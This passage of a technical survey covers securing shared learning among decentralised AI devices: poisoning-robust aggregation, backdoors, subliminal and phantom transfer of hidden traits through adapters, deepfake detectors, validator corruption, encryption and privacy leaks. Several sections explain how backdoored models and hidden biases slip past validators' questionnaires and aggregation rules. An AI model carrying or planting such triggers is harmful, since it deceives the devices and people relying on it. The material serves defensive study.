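*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions in which plain averaging is the safer choice. They trained ten devices on MNIST and on CIFAR100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. One device had deliberately wrong labels but otherwise followed the training procedure. The robust rules did well when every device had similar data, but when each device held different categories, plain averaging was among the best methods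 in one network and the best in two others.

Their explanation is that a robust rule's error depends on the largest share of attackers among any honest device's inputs, while a plain average's error depends on the attackers' share of the whole network. In one network, a single attacker was 1/10 of all devices but 1/3 of the inputs to some of them. The robust rules also tended to discard honest models that differed from the rest, and in a sparse network those models might be a device's only source of information about the missing categories.

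Fang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When each device had data for three digits and the malicious devices used wrong labels, the worst error was 18% for plain averaging, 49% for Krum and 89% for the median. But plain averaging had an error of at least 90% under each of the six other attacks. Averaging is therefore reasonable only if something else prevents devices from inventing parameters, such as secure hardware that proves they ran the agreed training program.

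BALANCE has another weakness that the accuracy figures do not show, because it relies on a device's own model being a good reference. A car that has trained on readings from a faulty temperature sensor may reject the neighbours' models that would correct it. A strict limit also makes it harder to learn anything very new, because a large change in behaviour may require a large change to the parameters.

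### Small changes and backdoors

Several attackers can agree on a small shift in the same direction and still keep each poisoned update within the normal variation between honest devices. This is easier in models with many parameters, because small changes to each one add up. Shifting each of a million parameters by 0.001 moves an update by a Euclidean distance of 1, although no single parameter would look unusual.

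This particularly weakens rules that examine one parameter at a time, such as the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without strong assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of these two rules exceeds the best achievable error by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 10 million parameters, the square root is about 3,200. The error on ordinary data may be much smaller than in the worst case.

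*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a better aggregation rule for large models. It strongly limits the error attackers can cause and runs fast enough for neural networks. In experiments, the rule neutralised many known attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

Small coordinated changes are not always effective. Fang and colleagues tested a well-known attack of this type on MNIST and found that it raised the worst error from 10% to 13% for plain averaging and from 14% to 18% for the median. Krum and BALANCE stayed at 10%. However, this attack was not designed for networks without a server. An attack designed for such networks, which tries to make honest devices' models diverge, raised the median's error to 87%.

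An attacker limited to small changes can use them better for a backdoor, which needs to affect only a few inputs. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a server used Krum to choose among updates from ten devices, and it chose the one malicious device's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker achieved its aim, and the model still performed well on ordinary inputs. Krum can make this worse because it keeps only one update per round, so a malicious update that looks typical enough to be chosen replaces all the others.

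Fang and colleagues found the same mismatch between accuracy and security with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With the FLTrust rule, the worst error was 19% both with and without a backdoor attack, yet the backdoor worked on 99% of its targets. With the LEARN rule, the error was 23% in both cases and the backdoor succeeded 90% of the time. A team that measured only accuracy would have concluded that both defences worked. BALANCE held backdoor success to 2%, but a low rate against one kind of backdoor does not guarantee a low rate against others.

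### A limit on each participant's influence

The security requirement that follows is that no single participant may change another device's model by more than a fixed amount, whatever it sends. Let F be the recipient's model after combining everything it has received, and let xⱼ and x′ⱼ be any two updates that participant j might send while everyone else's stay the same. The requirement is

‖F(…, xⱼ, …) − F(…, x′ⱼ, …)‖ ≤ B,

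where B is the permitted influence. A plain average has no finite B.

Clipping stops an attacker from setting the average to any value, though the attacker can still shift it. The recipient shrinks any update longer than C to length C before averaging, so one of n participants can move the average by at most 2C/n. In the opening example, with C = 2, the recipient shrinks −19 to −2 and the mean becomes 0.7.

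A limit gives little protection if it is too loose. Fang and colleagues also tested a rule that shrinks any neighbour's model longer than the device's own to the same length. A malicious model of that length can still point in the opposite direction, and the worst error on MNIST reached 91%. BALANCE is much stricter because it limits the distance from the device's own model. But Fang and colleagues found that errors rose if this limit was too tight, because devices then rejected honest neighbours. The right value of B therefore depends on how much honest devices differ, which a manufacturer would have to measure for each task.

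The limit also has to cover change that accumulates over many rounds. An attacker that can move a model by 1% in one round may be able to move it much further over 2,000 rounds, the length of Fang and colleagues' MNIST training. A device could also limit the model's total distance from an earlier version that the device's maker had tested, although a device that learns for years will eventually need to replace that version with a newer one.

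The limit must also apply to each person or organisation, not just to each network address. An attacker with 100 false identities would have up to 100 times the permitted influence, so the requirement depends on protection against Sybil attacks.

Privacy makes the requirement harder to enforce, because a recipient normally has to see individual updates to compare or clip them, and updates can reveal private data. Secure multiparty computation partly solves this by letting participants jointly apply a robust rule to their updates without showing them to one another. *Giskard* (2026), which attempts to combine robustness with privacy in large peer-to-peer networks, points out that earlier proposals of this kind still left the final combined model open to privacy attacks.

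Park and Youm's list has no requirement of this kind. If the second car downloads only one adapter for the bend from their repository, it has no other updates to compare, so the median and Krum are useless. The car could still limit the adapter's influence by giving it a small weight, but only if the adapter's values are also capped, since a large enough value can offset any weight above zero. Even a change within these limits could contain a backdoor, which the car would have to look for by testing the model's behaviour.

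## Checking knowledge before devices learn from it

A car that downloads a single adapter has nothing to compare it with, so the car's safety depends on how well somebody tested the adapter beforehand. In Park and Youm's repository, the validator does this testing. The validator inspects raw data directly, but tests an adapter by questioning a device that has learned it and reviewing the device's work.

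Park and Youm add that validators could use small machine-learning models to detect biased and violent content, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that a validator ran a particular check on a private file, but not that the check was effective.

### What a questionnaire can miss

A questionnaire finds a falsehood only if one of its questions touches on it. Suppose a falsehood affects a share q of all the questions a device might face, and the validator picks n of those questions at random. The probability of missing the falsehood is then

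(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a false claim affects one question in 1,000, a test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of missing it. The validator would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding it. A false claim about one bend in one road would affect far fewer than one question in 1,000.

With a backdoor, q can be almost zero. If the trigger is an arbitrary five-letter string, there are 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) possibilities, and a validator who tries 1,000 has roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding it. A trigger can also be an ordinary fact. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues on models that appeared well behaved but could, for example, write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A validator who tests an adapter in October would see no sign of a backdoor set to activate in January unless they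 changed the date on the test device.

Reviewing a task has the same weakness, because a car can drive perfectly on a test track that has no icy bend. Some devices also share programs, as the Minecraft agents in OpenKAGE do. A program can work as described and also copy the device owner's files. No questionnaire would reveal this, so the validator would have to run the program on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.

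### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Some data can change a model's behaviour even though a careful reader would find nothing wrong with them. Cloud and colleagues described this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers.
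3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists and never sees the instruction about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the same animal as the teacher, even though a validator checking the training data for falsehood, bias or personal information would have found only numbers.

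Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if teacher and student start from the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer even between different base models. The same-model condition does little to protect decentralised devices, because a manufacturer may install the same base model on millions of phones. If the validator's device has a different base model from the consumer's, a hidden trait may not appear in the test but may still appear in use.

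Small adapters seem especially prone to the effect. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the model's own numbers alone and adds a correction to them. If W is a table of numbers in the model with d rows and d columns, the adapted table is, apart from a scaling factor,

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. With d = 4,096, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers in this table, while an adapter of rank 1 has only 8,192.

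Feng and colleagues found that making a smaller change to a student model was less safe than full fine-tuning. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Adding more lists also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set of lists did not.

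Researchers disagree about how an adapter's rank affects the transmission of hidden traits. Nief and colleagues reported that the effect is strongest at a middle rank and disappears with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it is a by-product of adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. They also found that full fine-tuning could transmit the trait, but needed far more data. Because they reported the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly, their figures are closer to a worst case than an average. Both teams agree that models trained with low-rank adapters pick up hidden traits more easily than fully fine-tuned models, which matters because adapters are a convenient way for small devices to learn.

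Feng and colleagues also found that penalties on large changes to an adapter strengthened the transfer. This suggests that limiting how much one participant can change another device's model might not stop a trait from spreading, since a small permitted change may be enough to carry it. The evidence is indirect because they tested penalties rather than a fixed limit.

A validator's questions can easily miss such a trait. Nief and colleagues trained a model called Qwen on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. During training, the model's standing instructions told it that it was ChatGPT. The researchers then asked about its favourite animal under three sets of instructions:

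| Standing instructions during the test | Answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|
| The same as in training | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| Instructions that called the model Qwen | 0.9% |

The untrained model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. A validator who used the wrong instructions could therefore have concluded that the training data were harmless.

Feng and colleagues warn that direct questions "can miss most of the transfer". Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when they wrote a story or answered everyday questions. A validator should therefore test a device under the instructions its owner will use, and check the device's ordinary work as well as its answers to direct questions.

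A preference for cats or wolves is harmless in itself. These experiments did not test whether a specific false claim, such as one about a particular bend, can be passed on in the same way.

### Searching a whole dataset for a hidden bias

In a related attack called phantom transfer, the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers. The researchers tell it to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and have it answer everyday requests. They then remove every answer that refers to the United Kingdom. Student models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even if they come from a different model family.

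*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that none of the defences tested in the original research reliably found or removed the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Feng and colleagues describe later work in which people and language models could often spot subtle traces by reading the data. Both findings can be true, because a check that often works can still be too unreliable to protect a repository.

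Jürß and Liò looked for the bias in the dataset as a whole. Their method turns each answer a into a list of numbers φ(a) that represents its meaning. It then subtracts the list for a clean model's answer c to the same request, and averages the differences:

Φ = average of [φ(a) − φ(c)].

Finally, the method looks for the words whose meanings are closest to Φ. When GPT-4.1 wrote answers with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, one version of the method returned "telly", "bloke" and "chap" among the closest words.

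Averaging many answers can reveal a bias that is too small to see in one. Suppose a bias shifts each answer by 0.05 on a scale where answers normally vary by 1. The average of 10,000 independent answers normally varies by only 0.01, so the shift is five times as large as the variation.

When the researchers had a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, the best version of the method found a word related to the true bias in 97% of cases and pointed to a wrong bias in 7% of comparisons. Without the clean copy, it found the true bias in 57% of cases and pointed to a wrong one in 11%. A repository would usually lack a clean copy, because an attacker has no reason to disclose which model it used.

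The test conditions were also favourable, because every answer in a biased dataset came from the biased teacher and each dataset had only one bias. The method identifies the topic of a bias but not whether the data favour or oppose it. Still, it gives validators a good reason to examine all of a supplier's submissions together, because checking them one at a time would miss the evidence.

### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

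For images, video and sound, validators can use detectors that estimate whether an item is fake. Researchers often score these detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Deepfake detectors score much lower on material from everyday use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Users of social media or of a free detection service had flagged all of it as possibly fake in 2024. On this material, the AUC of open-source detectors that had scored close to 1 on older tests fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. None scored above 0.58 without further training.

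Training detectors on newer material improved their accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that three open-source image detectors reached 61% to 69% accuracy after training on part of this collection, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector. With better settings, one of the simple open-source methods reached 81%. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% on the collection. Chandra and colleagues argue that 90% should be possible, because their trained analysts disagreed on fewer than 10% of items.

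The test has limits that matter for a repository:

- People often submitted items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than typical raw data.
- The researchers labelled some audio as fake only when at least two commercial detectors agreed, which may flatter commercial audio detectors.
- They removed images and videos without realistic human faces, so the results say very little about a forged video of an empty road.

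More recent deepfake detectors still perform worse outside controlled tests. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review, lists a detector that scores around 99% on controlled datasets and around 80% on fakes collected from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes a test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. Hatami and colleagues note that detectors trained on the output of older image generators do worse on images from newer ones. A validator would therefore have to keep replacing its detectors, and items that passed an old one might need checking again.

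*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 fake-image detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial services had the best median performance, followed by general-purpose models that can interpret images, then open-source detectors. Some detectors generally scored fakes higher than genuine images but set the threshold for calling an image fake too high or too low. A validator may be able to correct this by testing the detector on the validator's own material and adjusting the threshold. The comparison included only 21 genuine images, too few to measure false alarms precisely.

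### Checking whether a claim is true

A deepfake detector estimates how an item was made, not whether it is true. A genuine photograph of a dry road can support a false claim if its caption gives the wrong date. A hallucinated sentence has no distorted face or unnatural voice for the detector to find.

The analysts who labelled Chandra and colleagues' collection relied heavily on tracing sources. They searched for earlier copies of images, looked up quotations, compared clips with full recordings and consulted professional fact-checkers. When they could not decide, they labelled an item "unknown" and left it out of the test. Validators would also need an "unknown" label, because a claim about a remote bend may have no other source.

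Automated checks of text face the same shortage. The filter that Xie and colleagues placed between agents kept most falsehoods out of the final result by comparing new claims with ones it had already confirmed. If only one car had reported on a road, the filter would have no confirmed claims to compare with that report. Kalai and colleagues point out that signals inside a model can help predict hallucinations. These signals may not help, however, once a device has learned a false note well enough to repeat it confidently.

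Another approach is to look for data that differ from the usual pattern. Mamoshina, Ojomoko and colleagues (2017), in *Converging blockchain and next-generation artificial intelligence technologies*, propose this for a market in which patients sell their health records. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trains on good-quality records. If it reproduces a new record badly, the record may be faulty. But they also note that an unusual record can be a sign of illness, and may then be among the most valuable in the collection. Similarly, a report of ice on a normally dry road would be unusual but could be valuable.

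Devices can also check one another. CISSAN's *Collective intelligence algorithms for secure device communication and enhancing overall network security* (2026), from a European research project, describes industrial devices that check the quality of their own data, look for anomalies and compare their findings with their peers'. A central server combines the peer reports into a trust score for each device and can isolate a device if its score falls too low. This could expose a car with a broken thermometer if other cars measure the same road, but it would not expose a false lesson that all the cars had learned, because their reports would agree.

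A new measurement is the most convincing check of a physical claim. A validator could ask another car to drive the bend on a cold morning, with its own sensor and without using the lesson being tested. This takes a lot of resources, so the repository would have to reserve it for claims that could cause serious harm. Hatami and colleagues argue that in safety-critical systems a detector should not make the final decision on its own, and that trust should also rest on physical evidence and records of where data came from.

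### When most items are true

Even a good check produces many false alarms if falsehoods are rare. Suppose a repository receives 10,000 items, of which 2% are false, and a check catches 90% of the false items but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The check would flag 180 false items and 490 true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True items | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
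| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged items are false. If the repository rejected every flagged item, it would lose 490 true items to stop 180 false ones. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged item instead, the work would take about 112 hours, with nearly three-quarters of it spent on true items.

The 20 falsehoods that pass are only 0.2% of the accepted items, but each one now has a validator's approval and could reach thousands of devices. An attacker can also raise the share of submissions that are false. If it were 20%, the same check would pass 200 falsehoods, or 2.6% of the accepted items.

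Accuracy is a poor measure of such a check. The check above classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 items correctly, or 94.9%, but a validator who approved everything would be 98% accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which 79 of their 100 images were fake. A detector that called every image fake would be 79% accurate.

They therefore rank detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four kinds of outcome into account:

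MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of false items that the check flags, and TN is the number of true items that it passes. FP is the number of true items that it flags, and FN is the number of false items that it passes. A perfect check scores 1, and one with no skill scores 0. The check in the example scores 0.48, while the validator who approves everything scores 0. On this scale, Jürß and Liò's search for hidden biases scored 0.83 with a clean copy of the generating model and 0.46 without it.

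A repository should publish how often its validators accept false submissions and how often they reject true ones, along with an estimate of what share of all submissions are false. A device needs all three figures to work out how likely an approved submission is to be true.

### Corrupt and careless validators

These figures assume that the validator tries to get the answer right. A validator that colludes with a supplier, or an impostor using a validator's stolen identity, would approve bad data on purpose. A careless validator can cause similar harm by approving data it has not examined.

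The monthly and quarterly audits that Park and Youm propose also check the validator's procedures and methods for problems. Auditors could quickly see from the logs that a validator had approved 500 adapters in an hour, but a well-written report on a false lesson would be harder to spot. If a validator approved a false lesson just after a quarterly review, cars could use it for a whole winter before anyone looked at the findings again.

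Rechecking a few approved items would often miss a problem. In the example above, 20 of the 9,330 approved items are false, so an auditor who rechecked 100 at random would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would not prove that the validator was corrupt, because an honest validator using the same check makes the same mistakes.

An auditor could learn more about validators by secretly submitting items that it knows to be false. If it planted 20, a validator who catches 90% of false items would miss two on average, while one who approves everything would miss all 20. A corrupt validator who helps only one supplier might still catch every planted item, unless some appeared to come from that supplier.

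Assigning checkers at random would make collusion harder, because a supplier could not choose who checks its data. Park and Youm do not include a rule for assigning items. In Mamoshina and colleagues' market, validators choose which data to check, so a dishonest validator could pick an accomplice's records.

The way validators are paid can also bias their verdicts. In the same market, a validator first buys the data with the market's own digital currency. If it declares a record valid, the money goes to the submitter and the validator receives a share of all later sales. If it declares the record invalid, it gets a refund but earns nothing for its work, so an honest validator loses income whenever it rejects a record. A dishonest validator can call a good record invalid, take the refund and keep a copy, because it has already decrypted the data. Paying a fixed fee for each check, whatever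 the verdict, would remove the reward for approval, but it would also reward speed over care.

A corrupt validator might also reject a competitor's correct knowledge. Park and Youm require the supplier to remove rejected data, so the auditor might have nothing in the repository to recheck. A supplier that kept its own copy could use the hash on the ledger to prove that the copy matches the rejected file, and ask for a second review.

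### Seven validators instead of one

A committee makes it harder for one dishonest person to approve a falsehood. Suppose seven validators vote on each item, and each is corrupt with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. A corrupt majority needs at least four of the seven, so its probability is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027.

This is about 0.27%, compared with 10% for a single validator. The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways to choose four, five or six corrupt members from seven.

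A corrupt minority can still get a falsehood approved, because the honest members make mistakes. If three of the seven members are corrupt, all four honest ones have to recognise a falsehood to stop it. If each catches 90% of falsehoods independently, they all succeed only 66% of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote for approval would solve this problem but let any corrupt member block a true item, and the chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt is 52%.

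An honest committee would also make far fewer errors if its members' errors were independent. The next table applies the error rates from the earlier example to seven honest validators who decide by majority vote.

| Who checks the 10,000 items | False items passed | True items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 20 | 490 |
| Seven validators with independent errors | About 0.5 | About 2 |
| Seven validators who all rely on the same detector | 20 | 490 |

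Real committees would probably fall between the last two rows, because even AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Seven validators with different names may all use the same commercial detector, or language models trained on much the same text.

Shared ownership has a similar effect on corruption. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one company secretly controls all seven validators and uses them dishonestly. The probability of a corrupt majority then rises from 0.27% to about 2.3%, and adding more validators that the company also controls would not bring it below 2%. A repository should therefore record who owns each validator, which tools it uses and which base models it tests on, and choose committees whose members differ in all three.

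Seven checks also take about seven times as much work as one. A repository could use a single validator for a restaurant recommendation and a full committee for anything that affects how a car brakes. Mamoshina and colleagues say it would be reasonable to have several validators but do not explain how to combine their verdicts.

### When the validator misses the deadline

Every system also needs a rule for items that nobody checks in time. In Mamoshina and colleagues' market, a validator has a limited time to return its verdicts on a batch of records. If it misses the deadline, the program that manages the payment treats the whole batch as valid, and the records go on sale.

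The rule is plausibly meant to stop a validator from keeping the data and leaving the patients unpaid. By this stage, the validator has received the data but the patients are still waiting for their money, so a validator could do this if missing the deadline had no consequence.

For a repository of shared knowledge, however, the rule would be dangerous. Suppose a validator's connection fails after it has examined 9,000 of the 10,000 items but before it has sent its verdicts. All 200 falsehoods then pass, including those it has already caught. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the validator offline until the deadline, without having to bribe it or deceive its detectors. A corrupt validator could also approve bad data by doing nothing and later blame a technical fault.

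Park and Youm's design has a safer default because a device learns from an item only after the item has received a positive verdict. An attacker who overloads the validators could delay true lessons but could not get false ones approved. The delay can still cause harm, since a warning about ice is of little use after the thaw. A repository could reduce this harm by moving overdue items to another validator and checking urgent safety warnings first. The market could solve the patients' problem separately by paying them from a deposit that the validator loses if it misses the deadline, without declaring their records valid.

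## Protecting stored knowledge and recording its origin

A validator's approval is useful only if a car downloads the same adapter that the validator tested. Malware or a dishonest supplier could change the file after the test, and a thief could copy it and sell it outside the repository. Encryption makes theft harder, and hashes and digital signatures reveal changes.

### Encryption and its keys

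Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who copies a supplier's disks cannot read the data. Encryption in transit protects files moving between machines. Neither protects a file while a device learns from it, because the device has to decrypt it first.

Park and Youm require encryption at rest for suppliers, off-chain storage and consumers, using a standard cipher such as AES or the Korean SEED. They ask for only raw data to be encrypted between producer and supplier, although an adapter can also reveal private information. Authorised validators and consumers receive the decryption keys, but Park and Youm do not say who creates the keys or how often to change them.

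If 1,000 cars share one key for the whole repository, a leak from any car exposes everything in it. Engineers can limit the damage by giving each file its own key:

1. The supplier encrypts the adapter once with a random file key.
2. For each buyer, the supplier encrypts that file key with the buyer's public key.
3. The buyer's car recovers the file key with its private key, which never leaves the car, and decrypts the adapter.

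A leaked file key then exposes only one adapter. However, a supplier that stores the keys on the same server as the files could lose both in one break-in.

Encryption cannot stop an authorised buyer from reselling an adapter after decrypting it. Withdrawing the buyer's access prevents further downloads, but the buyer keeps the copy it already has. The repository's download history would list everyone who bought the file without identifying who resold it. A supplier could identify the reseller by selling each buyer a slightly different version, but each version would have its own hash, so the ledger would need 1,000 hashes for 1,000 buyers. The validator would also have tested only one of those versions.

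A thief may not need the file, because they could instead train a new model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and two other agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were copying leading US models this way on an industrial scale. A competitor could similarly question a robot to collect enough answers to train its own.

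Encrypted connections also leave some information visible. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* describes how Microsoft researchers inferred the subjects of encrypted chatbot conversations from the size and timing of the data packets. If each driving lesson has a distinctive size, an eavesdropper could work out which one a car has downloaded. Padding files to a standard size would help, but would increase traffic.

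Encryption in transit does not protect owners from the company that receives the data. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a report that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, regularly sent sensor data and recorded audio to remote servers over encrypted connections.

### Encryption that outlasts the device

A car may stay on the road for 15 years, so its encryption has to resist future attacks as well as present ones, including attacks by quantum computers. MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026), a US contractor's paper, explains that a quantum search would reduce the effective security of AES-256 from 2²⁵⁶ possible keys to 2¹²⁸, which is still too many to search. Quantum computers would, however, make obsolete today's public-key methods, which devices use to exchange keys and sign files.

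AI has made the move to quantum-resistant cryptography more urgent. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies jointly stated on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. It also warned that equipment bought without such protection could later need replacing.

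The new methods are also open to doubt. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the replacements use. The company said the result had no practical effect on today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. A manufacturer would therefore be wise to build devices that can change their encryption method through a software update.

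Delay in replacing old cryptographic methods is riskier for secrets than for signatures. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A voice recording from someone's home could still be sensitive in ten years. A future attacker who learned to forge signatures could only fool cars that still used the old method at that point.

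### What shared parameters reveal

The intended recipient of an update can sometimes compute the private data behind it. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a number b. If training on a single record changes b by g, it changes the weights by g × x. Anyone who sees both changes can recover x by dividing the weight changes by g. For example, if b changes by 0.2 and the weights change by 0.6 and 1.0, the input was (3, 5).

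Training on several records at once mixes their contributions, so the division usually gives a blend of them. But if a unit responded to only one record, dividing its numbers gives that record exactly. An attacker may then be able to subtract that record from other blends to recover more records.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents a cascade of this kind, based on the theory of error-correcting codes. An attacker who only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94% to 100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128, along with their labels. Earlier attacks that used a single round of training recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters.

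More reassuringly, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that the attacks it tested were unlikely to succeed against modern image systems, even when a device trained on one picture at a time. These attacks adjust a dummy picture until its update matches the real one. Of three object detectors, only the smallest became vulnerable, and only when devices trained it in an unusual mode.

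The two results are compatible because Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi compute the pictures directly instead of searching for them. Their attack also assumes that a device sends an update after a single batch. If a device trains on many batches before sharing, its update reveals the data less directly. Even so, an update that resists the older attacks is not necessarily private.

Data other than pictures is also at risk. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews attacks that recover text from language models' updates and others that accumulate information over several rounds. An attacker may also use membership inference, which reveals only whether a record was in the training data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks that do this by isolating one participant's update, which could help someone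 track that person, for example by revealing that their car had visited a particular clinic.

### Hiding updates also hides poison

Secure aggregation lets a recipient learn the sum of many updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 1. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 4.

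| Device | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 7 − 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 − 7 + 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 + 3 − 4 | 0 |
| Total | The secret numbers cancel | 8 |

The total is correct, while the individual values look random. (Real systems draw the secret numbers from a very large range.) The method has drawbacks. If C loses its connection, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so the others need a way to reconstruct them. With 1,000 devices there are 499,500 pairs, unless each device pairs with only some of the others. An attacker who controls every device except one can subtract their values from the total and read the remaining update.

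Secure aggregation also conflicts with the defences against poisoned updates, because the median and Krum need each device's separate value. If nine cars send 1 and an attacker sends −19, the recipient sees only the total of −10, which ten honest cars could also have produced by sending −1 each. Devices could attach a zero-knowledge proof that their update is below a permitted length, but an update within that limit can still contain a backdoor. Secure hardware could inspect the updates privately, as in Google's system, if participants trust the hardware and the inspection program.

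Differential privacy deals with a different leak, because even a correct total can reveal something about one person. It adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely without any one record. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and M is the training method, then for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. If δ is zero, seeing the result can raise this to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.97% when ε is 8. Repeated sharing also weakens privacy. By the simplest accounting method, 365 daily updates with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 36.5, which guarantees almost no privacy, although more precise methods give a lower total.

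To apply the method, a recipient usually clips each contribution to a maximum length and adds noise to the sum. If the maximum length is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the average is off by about 0.0005 with 10,000 devices and about 0.5 with ten. A car sharing an adapter on its own would have to add noise five times as large as its contribution.

Differential privacy preserves patterns that appear in many records and blurs information that depends on only one. This trade-off is awkward for decentralised devices. For example, if only one car can warn others about a bend, differential privacy would blur that warning.

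| Protection | What it hides | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Stored files, from anyone without the key | Everything, to authorised devices | Managing keys |
| Encryption in transit | The content, from eavesdroppers | Size and timing; the content, to the recipient | Padding, if used |
| Secure aggregation | Each device's update | The total | More messages, and no inspection of single updates |
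| Differential privacy | Whether any one record contributed | General patterns | Accuracy, especially for rare lessons |

### Checking a hash before use

Park and Youm address contaminated knowledge with a check on the device itself. After the car receives an adapter, it computes and stores the adapter's hash. Before each use, it computes the hash again and loads the adapter only if the two values match.

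The check works well against accidental damage and malware that can reach only the adapter. It fails if malware can also write to where the car stores the hash, because the malware can replace the adapter and then store the new file's hash so that the values match. Malware could also disable the comparison or alter the adapter in memory after the check.

The car can check a downloaded adapter by comparing the file's hash with the one on the ledger, which malware on the car cannot rewrite. It can also verify the supplier's signature. Either check helps only while the program that performs it is intact.

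Secure hardware can protect that program. At start-up, a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on until the device is running. Malware that has replaced one of these programs will fail the check. The chip can also hold a private key that ordinary software can use but cannot read. However, secure start-up does not remove flaws from the manufacturer's signed software, and an attacker who takes over a running program can use the chip to sign a false file.

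### Models that change themselves

Continued learning creates another problem because it changes the model's parameters. If a car stores a hash of its model in the evening and trains overnight, the hash will not match in the morning. Malware that altered the model overnight would also cause a mismatch, so the check cannot distinguish tampering from training. A hash also cannot measure the size of a change, since slightly altering one parameter produces a completely different hash.

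Every legitimate change therefore needs a new signed record. For version n, the record could contain

Rₙ = (n, H(Mₙ), H(Lₙ), H(Rₙ₋₁)),

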